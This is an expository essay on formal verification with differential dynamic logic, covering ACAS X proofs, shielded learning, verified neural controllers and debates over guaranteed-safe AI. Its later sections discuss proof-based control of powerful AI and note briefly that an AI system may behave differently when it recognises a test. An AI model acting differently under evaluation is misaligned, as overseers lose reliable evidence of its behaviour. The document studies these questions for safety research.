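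Some of the constants also came from the logs. Ishii set T to 0.03 s, the longest control step in the recordings, although the software permits steps of up to 0.06 s. The acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² covered most recorded values, but accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² occurred and counted as violations.

### What zero misses can support

The true miss rate may be above zero even if no misses occur in a finite number of windows. If each window independently has a miss with probability p, the chance of no misses in n windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n windows without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

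At the wider tolerances, the simpler simulator produced about 2,220 to 2,360 windows that met all the conditions. The rule gives an upper limit of about 0.13% for the miss rate among such windows. AWSIM produced fewer windows, so its limit is higher, at about 0.2%.

These limits are too optimistic because the windows are not independent. They can overlap, and many come from the same task. Tasks are a fairer unit, and the rule gives a limit of about 1.9% for the 156 tasks that produced logs in the simpler simulator and 2.1% for AWSIM's 144 tasks.

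Even the tasks share some of their routes. Ishii picked 100 road segments at random and paired each with every destination within a certain range. If all tasks from the same segment count as one trial, n is at most 100 and the limit is at least 3%.

Missing data weakens the result further. The analysis left out tasks that had no logs, as well as windows that did not cover the whole way to the target, so a drive that broke off early could not count as a miss. Whatever the limit is, it applies only to similar tasks on the same map in the same simulator, not to a real car in Shinjuku or any other city.

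To support a failure rate below one in a million tasks by the same method, Ishii would need three million independent tasks without a miss. Recorded runs can therefore show that a model is roughly right and where it becomes inaccurate, but a safety argument about very rare failures has to rely on something else, such as physical limits on what the machine can do.

### ACAS X and its table of advice

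ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and issues advisories, which tell them how to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace an older system. Its core is a table of scores for each possible advisory. Software computed the scores by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters. The table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct dL proof.

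In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, for each advisory, a region of positions and speeds in which following it is safe. Their hybrid program may issue an advisory only inside that advisory's region, and they proved that two aircraft then never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The theorem covers any system that respects the regions. They checked separately whether ACAS X respects them by looking up its advisories in its table.

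The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot obeys each advisory after at most a fixed delay.
- While changing to the advised vertical speed, the pilot accelerates at a guaranteed minimum rate, normally a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

The comparison with the table also assumes that ACAS X knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

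Each region has two equivalent descriptions. One refers to every future moment of the flight and suits the proof. The other is a direct formula that a computer can evaluate for each table entry. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents an automatic method for generating such formulas. It reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof from the first description to the second.

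In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in which no advisory was yet in force, assuming that the pilot reacts at once. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's output lay outside the safe region. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and closing at 200 feet per second. If nobody reacts, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. ACAS X advises the climbing aircraft's pilot not to climb. A pilot who then levels off at the minimum rate passes about 30 feet below the intruder.

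Such a conflict is not necessarily a fault in ACAS X. The system is designed to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, so it may begin with a mild advisory and strengthen it later. The proved regions are also sufficient but not always necessary for safety, and a few advisories outside them are harmless.

**Advisories that can still be corrected.** *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a more lenient standard, under which an advisory is "safeable" if a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. The paper compared a newer version of the table with this standard at all 648 billion combinations of the table's grid values, and with the original standard at the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was yet in force. Doing this for 16 sets of assumptions about pilots took about eight days on a 480-core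 cluster.

Around 15 billion situations violated the original standard although a safe alternative existed. Only 32 million to 899 million violated the lenient standard, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of these, both aircraft are descending, the intruder is 300 feet higher and 1,500 feet away, and ACAS X tells the pilot to keep descending, although advice to climb would have worked. Even the strongest later advice to descend cannot get the aircraft out of the way.

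Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. It covers only the grid points, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them in flight, and only the core table, not the rest of the system. They turned many of the conflicts into test encounters. In many of the encounters that violated only the original standard, the complete ACAS X resolved the conflict by issuing further advisories. They also gave the designers encounters based on violations of the lenient standard. The designers had already found the do-not-climb problem through their own simulations and were addressing it in a later version. The proof therefore contributed somewhat less in practice there, but the designers' finding confirms that the regions identify real problems.

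The least realistic assumption is that the intruder flies straight, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) by using differential game logic, an extension of dL in which two players make independent decisions. In their most general model, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration repeatedly, within a known limit, and the system can correct its advice later. A separate, simpler model allows limited horizontal manoeuvres.

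The new theorem covers more intruder behaviour than the earlier one but less pilot behaviour. The earlier theorem covers every way of obeying an advisory, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that the pilot always has some way of flying that avoids a near collision. Against an intruder that can accelerate vertically, the strategy in their proof adds the intruder's maximum acceleration to the pilot's usual minimum. If the intruder can accelerate at a quarter of gravity, this strategy requires the pilot to accelerate at half of gravity, twice the usual minimum. The theorem gives no guarantee for a pilot who responds only as strongly as the FAA assumes.

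## Applying the proof to a neural-network controller

Jeannin and colleagues could compare ACAS X with their safe regions because the system's advice comes from a table, which a computer can read entry by entry. Other researchers have trained neural networks to give similar advice. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs score well. It has no table entries to check, and an engineer can tell very little from the parameters about its output for an untested input.

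A dL guarantee does not require anyone to understand the network, because the controller monitor checks only its decisions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe three ways to use it:

1. Override unsafe decisions. Software checks each decision while the machine runs and substitutes the fallback controller's action if the check fails. VeriPhy's wrapper works this way.
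2. Restrict the choice, which is known as shielding. Software checks all the available actions, and the machine takes the one that the network rates highest among those that pass. Engineers can do this during training as well as in use.
3. Verify the network. Before the machine runs, a tool proves that the network's decision passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with 42.5 m of room, and can coast as well as accelerate or brake. Accelerating requires 42.814 m and coasting requires 42 m. If the network rates accelerating highest and coasting next, an override makes the car brake, while a shield lets it coast. A network that passed verification would never rate accelerating highest in this state. Verification therefore needs no fallback, which makes it suitable for machines with no obvious safe action. All three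 methods depend on the physics following the model.

### Learning inside a verified model

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, so it may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the shield, a component that gives the program a list of safe actions at every step.

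A year later, Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* took that list from a dL proof. In each cycle, their algorithm first runs the model monitor on the last change of state. If the change fits the model, the program may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

The restriction is removed when the model proves wrong because a wrong model no longer justifies its list of safe actions, and the action needed to restore safety may be one the list excludes. Fulton and Platzer's theorem does not cover this case. It guarantees that the system stays safe throughout learning only if the model explains the result of every permitted action in every state. The theorem also assumes that the program observes the entire state directly.

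They tested the algorithm on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned behaviour from each of 12,848 starting states. In half of the experiments, the simulator also moved the cars' relative position by two units with 5% probability, a shift the model does not allow.

| Training and environment | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
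| Shielded, model accurate | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unshielded, model accurate | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Shielded, positions shifted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unshielded, positions shifted | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shielded car avoided crashes mostly by falling too far behind the car in front, which happened from 96% of the starting states. The safety condition does not require the car to keep up. The theorem no longer applied with the shifts, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all of the shielded car's crashes to the injected faults. The shield still prevented nearly all crashes, but this result is experimental and applies to small shifts.

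They also tried rewarding the program for returning to states that fit the model. At the largest disturbance they tested, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34. At the smallest, crashes fell from three to two, which could easily be chance.

### Learning which model is right

A shield built on one model gives no guarantee once the system stops behaving as that model predicts. Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it.

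For the braking car, the candidates might be braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car may at first accelerate only if it has at least 70.0 m of room, the distance required for the weakest brakes. If it then brakes and slows at 5 m/s², the other two candidates are ruled out and the required distance falls to 42.8 m. Cruising would not have distinguished the candidates, so one version of the algorithm prioritizes safe actions that do.

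The safety theorem requires the true model to be among the candidates. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², every candidate is wrong and the theorem does not apply, although the monitors will probably detect the problem at the first hard stop. To make the set more likely to include the true model, Fulton and Platzer provide automatic edits that change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move.

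In a simulated car-following task with an unknown factor on the acceleration, the new method had no safety violations, while the 2018 method crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes. The test satisfied the theorem's main condition by design, because the correct factor was among the candidates.

Discarding a model after one contradictory observation is also risky with real sensors, because noise can produce an observation that contradicts the true model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidate models with unknown quantities and statistical bounds on them. The dL proof treats the bounds as symbols, so the shield can permit more actions as measurements tighten the bounds, without a new proof.

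Each estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept, typically about one in a million. Suppose only the car's braking strength is unknown, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If a single reading of 5 m/s² uses the whole one-in-a-million budget, the shield can assume a braking strength of only 2.62 m/s², and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 79.8 m ahead of it before it may accelerate. If 100 independent readings average 5 m/s², the shield can assume 4.76 m/s² for the same budget, and the car needs 44.9 m.

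The learning program may choose how to allocate the budget and how much weight to give each measurement, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable readings and discard the rest. For the same reason, it must not reuse an observation in a later cycle.

This improves on a fixed worst-case bound, but the guarantee depends on the noise distribution as well as the equations. If the errors are larger than the designers assumed, or the readings share an error, the true failure probability may be far above one in a million.

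### Proving a network safe before it runs

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE for verifying the network itself. Write g for the network, s for its input and a⁺ for its decision, and let M be the controller monitor and J the loop invariant. The condition to prove is

```
J(s) ∧ a⁺ = g(s)  →  M(s, a⁺)      for every input s
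```

If this condition holds, the safety formula is still valid when g replaces the verified controller, because every decision g makes passes M and so preserves J from one cycle to the next.

For the simple car from Prebet and colleagues, whose controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep the position p positive, the condition is p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0. For T = 0.1 s, consider a network with a single unit:

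```
v⁺ = −5 · max(0, p − 1)
```

Networks commonly use units of the form max(0, z), known as ReLUs, which make the output a patchwork of linear pieces. This one has two:

- For p ≤ 1, the velocity is 0, so p + Tv⁺ = p, which is positive.
- For p > 1, p + Tv⁺ = p − 0.5(p − 1) = 0.5p + 0.5, which is also positive.

Those two cases cover every position and a drive of any length. If training had produced 20 instead of 5, the second expression would be 2 − p, and the condition would fail for every p ≥ 2. At p = 3, the car would drive backwards at 40 m/s and reach −1 within the cycle. The positions from 2 upwards are a counterexample region, a set of inputs that belong to one linear piece and violate the condition.

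For realistic models this is much harder. Each additional ReLU can double the number of linear pieces, and conditions such as v² ≤ 2B(m − x) are curved, but efficient network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, approximates the curves with straight lines and divides the inputs into tiles. An existing verifier then searches each tile for violations. Some of the violations it finds result only from the approximation, so N³V checks every suspect region again with the exact curves, which is comparatively easy because the network is linear there. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for networks made of linear pieces, the tool reports a violation exactly when one exists within the chosen input range.

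Engineers check the network only over the range of inputs they expect, because it may behave arbitrarily on inputs far from its training data. That range is a further assumption. In the dL model, it appears as a test at the end of each cycle, which discards every run that leaves the range. If a car-following network passes the check for distances up to 100, the guarantee has no time limit, but it holds only while the distance stays below 100. Engineers need a separate argument or a runtime check for larger distances.

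In the car-following study, a network with four layers of 64 units took unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then started about 13% of further training runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency-braking controller could take over. The final check took about two minutes.

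This approach was compared with four tools that simulate the network and the physics together for a limited time. Only one of them proved anything, and it proved safety for 0.1 s on 0.009% of the states.

Good test results are a weak substitute for a proof. One network steered a simulated airship around obstacles for 30,000 time steps without crashing, yet N³V found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the network's input space. The simulator drew the wind at random, so the dangerous sequences of gusts almost never occurred.

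### Networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues then checked a published set of collision-avoidance networks against the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. Each network is used after one particular previous advisory. It has six layers of 45 units and rates nine possible advisories. The check covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible near collision.

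| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
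| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, a pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network advises descending at that rate instead. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near collision that different advice would have prevented.

The two "safe" results are limited in scope. Like the earlier dL work, the check does not cover the output "clear of conflict", so a network could pass and still fail to warn the pilot. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks too, using a partial search. The results also concern research networks, not the ACAS X table itself.

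The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how finely the network's linear pieces divide the unsafe inputs. A network with 49,428 regions is not necessarily nine times as likely to cause a collision as one with 5,259.

These networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Some other tools handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs, while the safety theorem requires checking every input in the invariant.

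The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* by Teuber and colleagues addresses this gap. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) continues the work of connecting network verifiers to theorem provers.

### A highway-driving network

Prebet and colleagues applied all three methods to the ABZ 2025 conference's case study, in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. They restricted the problem to a single straight lane and mainly studied the case where the network's car follows another.

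Let x and v be the position and speed of the network's car, z and w those of the car in front, and L the length of a car. B is the weakest braking of the network's car, and C is the strongest braking of the car in front. Apart from limits on speeds and accelerations, the precondition is

```
x + L ≤ z   ∧   x + v²/2B + L < z + w²/2C
```

If both cars brake now, the rear car must stop more than a car's length behind where the front car stops. Prebet and colleagues proved that a verified controller then keeps the cars at least L apart, however long they drive. The front car may change its acceleration at any time. The rear car's reaction time may vary up to T, and its braking may vary but must be at least B.

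The network rates three actions: brake, idle and accelerate. A second theorem shows that if the highest-rated action passes the controller monitor for every input in the invariant, the guarantee applies to the car with the network in control. Neither of the two trained networks met this condition.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic in training | Simulator's default | Each car starts an emergency stop with 15% probability per control round |
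| Starting states in training | Simulator's default | 80% satisfy the invariant |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled drives, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The first network had learned from traffic that rarely braked hard, and the simulator always gave its car the strongest possible brakes, although the specification allows weaker ones. The network performed flawlessly in default traffic, but when the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car had the weakest brakes allowed, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. With either an override or a shield, it did not crash in any of the 1,000 drives.

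For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common in training and fixed the car's braking at exactly 5 m/s². They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 sampled drives with a braking front car, which seems to contradict its higher counts in the verification rows.

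Unlike the sampled drives, the simulations that Prebet and colleagues used to find crashes started from inputs that the verifier had already identified as violations. The counts are therefore numbers of confirmed failures, not crash rates. They are also a poor basis for ranking the networks, because the second verification covered up to five cars and assumed different brakes. These differences may account for some of the increase, which the paper does not explain.

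The counts show that the second network is unsafe in thousands of situations that 1,000 successful drives did not reveal. By the rule of three, those drives put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the crash rate from similar starting states, but they give no bound for the states that the verifier found.

Even the verified scenario assumes favourable traffic. With more than two cars, each additional car must be faster than the one behind it. This rules out the front car hitting another car and stopping abruptly, which would slow it much more sharply than braking at C.

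### When the simulator and the model disagree

Before training the first network, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not follow the case study's specification. The action "brake" is specified to slow the car down, but in the supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by one step, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up.

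This undermines every use of the monitor. Braking is the fallback, and the monitor always permits it when the car is behind, so an override could order the car to accelerate towards an obstacle. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own networks in a configuration where actions set the acceleration directly. Their results do not cover the networks supplied with the case study.

The simulator's motion did not match the differential equations either, because the simulator used Euler steps. In 181 of the second network's crashes in default traffic, and 40 with a braking front car, the car would have crashed even if it had braked immediately, which the dL theorem rules out. With smaller steps, the crashes under immediate braking disappeared, but almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

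A third mismatch affected the shield, which under the 2018 algorithm stops restricting actions whenever the model monitor fails. Early experiments showed that the simulator's motion differed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a weaker check, which tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to relax its speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

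The weaker check leaves the shield active but removes the evidence that the theorem applies. The proof that a permitted action preserves the invariant depends on the model's equations, which the check no longer tests. As the earlier example with 4 m/s² brakes showed, a car with weak brakes can satisfy the invariant for some time while its motion already contradicts the model.

Prebet and colleagues' claim that the override and the shield provably avoid the crashes is correct for the dL model. The simulator departs from that model, so its record of no crashes in 1,000 drives is good experimental evidence but isn't covered by a theorem. The override was also a Python version without VeriPhy's proofs about compiled code.

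They acknowledge that when the model and the simulator disagree, the model may be the one that is wrong. They had a written specification to settle the question, but many projects have none. Engineers can find such problems with little effort by running the full model monitor on simulator logs before they train a network. If the check fails in most states, they should correct the model or the simulator first.

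### Perception supplies the inputs

Even a network that passed verification would have a guarantee only for correct inputs. The highway network receives positions and speeds as numbers, and other software has to obtain them from cameras or radar. The chain from the road to the car's motion has four links:

| Link | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|
| Sensors and perception software produce positions and speeds | Assumption |
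| The network turns these numbers into ratings for three actions | Proof, if verification succeeds |
| Other software turns the highest rating into an acceleration | Assumption |
| The cars move according to the differential equations | Assumption, which a full model monitor can test |

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead, but the perception software reports 60 m. Accelerating is correct at 60 m, so a verified network may choose it. A shield or an override would permit it too, because the monitor uses the same reported distance. But the car needs 40 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the obstacle.

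If the error in the network's input has a known bound, engineers can include it in the model, as Mitsch and colleagues did for robots. The network then has to choose an action that is safe for every true state compatible with that input. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the same problem with a different technique. Neither approach helps when the software fails to detect a pedestrian, because no useful bound covers that error.

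Learning with several candidate models has a similar limit. In one of Fulton and Platzer's 2019 examples, a pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing, and the car has to be safe in both cases. This covers uncertainty about what the pedestrian will do, but the software must first detect the pedestrian and measure their position.

Some systems use a single network to turn camera images directly into control actions, with no separate perception step. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) discusses how hard it is to specify safety for such systems, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends formally constrained learning to them. The VerSAILLE condition needs an invariant written in terms of the network's inputs, which is a short inequality when those inputs are positions and speeds. An invariant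 over images would need a formula for which combinations of pixel values show an obstacle 40 m away, and nobody has one.

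## What the gap implies for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want safety guarantees for AI systems in general, not just for cars and aircraft. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should have to demonstrate a quantitative safety guarantee. They argue that tests alone cannot provide one, because testers may miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

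### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may be a proof for all inputs, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as the computation continues.

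Each component has a counterpart in dL, but none of them matches exactly:

| Guaranteed-safe AI | Counterpart in dL | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The plant, plus any program for the environment, such as env | dL assigns no probabilities, and people write its models by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept models that software learns from data |
| Safety specification | The safety condition, such as x ≤ m | A dL condition compares a few numbers. "Causes no harm" has no agreed formula |
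| Verifier | KeYmaera X | KeYmaera X proves a formula or fails to. It does not calculate risks |
| AI system | ctrl, or a neural network behind a controller monitor | A car's controller outputs an acceleration. A general AI system outputs text, code and plans |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models, such as those for aircraft and self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. That seems too generous for the models that dL users write. Platzer and Quesel proved that a simple train model covers a more detailed one, but nobody has derived a car's constant braking rate from fundamental physics, and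 real brakes fade, so the braking-car model is closer to level 3.

Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. This requirement is the transfer condition, an empirical premise that the verifier cannot check because it works only on the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling that premise with a probability. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. If a proof covers n steps of the model, the real system should then meet the specification with a probability of at least

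```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

For a car that makes ten decisions a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. To keep the result above 99%, ε must be at most about 1 in 3.6 million. The proof does not help estimate ε. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes almost 11 million independent steps without an error, or about 300 hours of driving. Consecutive steps on the same road are far from independent, so the real requirement is much larger.

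### Proof as a means of controlling AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. They want hardware that acts only when given a proof of safety. Computer chips would run only programs that come with such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would check a proof before each action. Checking a proof takes little computation and does not require trusting the AI that found it.

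Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". The braking car shows the limit of that argument, because its theorem rules out collisions only for cars that fit the model. A car with brakes of 4 m/s² doesn't fit the model, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, which amounts to assuming the transfer condition.

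The assumption is most plausible for software. One of the nearer-term goals of guaranteed-safe AI is a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. The program and the specification are both formal objects, so the model leaves out much less, although an attacker may still exploit the hardware.

### An objection from the 1980s

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the specification would have been based on the same model as the program, and that model did not include the moon.

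Smith distinguishes the program, the model it is written in terms of, and the world. Logic provides a theory of how a program relates to a model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Because a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions agree, Smith proposes replacing the term "correctness" with "relative consistency". A specification can also fail to capture what its writer intended. A program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies a specification for two numbers whose product is 14, even if the writer wanted 2 and 7.

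Smith argues that simulation does not close the gap either, because a simulator is also built on a model. The Autoware and highway-driving studies both have this limitation.

In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) draws a harsher conclusion, arguing that deduction cannot guarantee how any physical machine will perform. People can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical machine.

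Ten verification researchers called this a straw man in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), an exchange of letters in the same journal, saying their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims. He distinguished absolute verification, which applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive.

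*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) defends verification as a branch of applied mathematics. As in other engineering, theorems about a model are useful for the physical world to the extent that the model fits it. Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating a model as the thing it represents. Models of computers usually fit well, but Barwise expects much more trouble with models of users and surroundings, which involve human psychology.

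The dispute was partly about a claim by Hoare, whom Barwise quoted as saying that deduction can reveal all the consequences of executing a program. A reader pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that an environment could be either the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare's claim is true only in the second sense, and then it is only as useful as the description is accurate.

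McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguishes two kinds of specification, with a program that directs aircraft landings as the example. One kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs, such as when it tells a pilot to land. The other requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on radar, radios and pilots following instructions. Proving that the program meets the second kind is possible only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. The braking car's theorem is of this second kind, because x ≤ m is about the car, and the plant is the theory of how the car behaves.

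Fetzer was right that no proof makes a physical outcome certain. But this is equally true of a footbridge and a missile warning system, so we can't use it to decide which systems to trust. Whether to trust a system depends on how well people can model it and its surroundings.

### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that adequate models are out of reach for the AI threats that matter most. One example is the proposal that DNA synthesis machines make only sequences that are provably safe for humans. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

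Such a simulation would also require data on the body's initial state. Dickson cites a project that mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Guaranteeing that a chatbot will not spread misinformation is even harder, because its developers do not know whose mind they would have to model.

The Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars is another example. Engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

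Dickson's claim that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour is correct only for unconditional guarantees. Conditional ones exist, such as the VeriPhy theorem about a robot's machine code, which assumes, among other things, that the sensors are accurate and the motors carry out their commands.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not one with different wiring. Platzer's bouncing-ball file, renamed as a car, raises the same problem. Dickson concludes that any such proof would need continuous physical inspections to support it.

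In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time analysing specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by saying that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because the dL formula for the braking car shows where the assumption about brakes enters, so engineers know what to measure. However, they may still be unable to test the assumption.

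### How the defences compare with dL practice

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers these objections in detail. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues that the approach deserves serious investment but does not claim that it is certain to succeed. The main defences are to choose narrow tasks, use conservative models, accept probabilistic bounds and check the model at runtime.

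In the dL case studies, useful guarantees have depended on having only a few variables, all measurable, known bounds on whatever is uncertain, sensing fast enough to act on, and a safe fallback action. The table below applies these requirements to three tasks.

| Requirement | Braking car | DNA synthesizer with a list of banned sequences | Chatbot that must not mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few measured variables | Position and speed | The sequence in the order | Readers' beliefs, which the chatbot cannot measure |
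| Known bounds | Weakest brakes, longest delay | The machine's rate of synthesis errors | No known limit on how people use an answer |
| Fast sensing | Ten readings a second | The machine reads the order before it starts | Harm may appear weeks later |
| Safe fallback | Brake | Refuse the order | Refuse to answer, but earlier answers remain in circulation |

Narrowing the task works well for the synthesizer. As a comment published with Dickson's article points out, the actual proposals include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much easier property to prove than safety for humans. However, someone still has to choose the list of forbidden sequences. The theorem does not cover a new pathogen missing from that list, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them later.

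Ammann's second defence is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is correct for any temperature under 50. In dL, replacing a := −B with any deceleration of at least B uses the same principle.

Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way, as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check. Mitsch and colleagues' robot proofs already do this for moving obstacles. By their formula, a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s increases the room the baseline car needs from 42.8 m to 49.0 m. This bound is practical because walking speed is limited and the safety condition depends only on where people are.

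A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows readers to do anything after seeing a message, almost every message could lead to harm, and the verifier must reject nearly all of them. Similarly, the car whose disturbance bound equals its braking strength is never allowed to accelerate. A narrower model would require evidence that people never react in the excluded ways, and nobody has that evidence.

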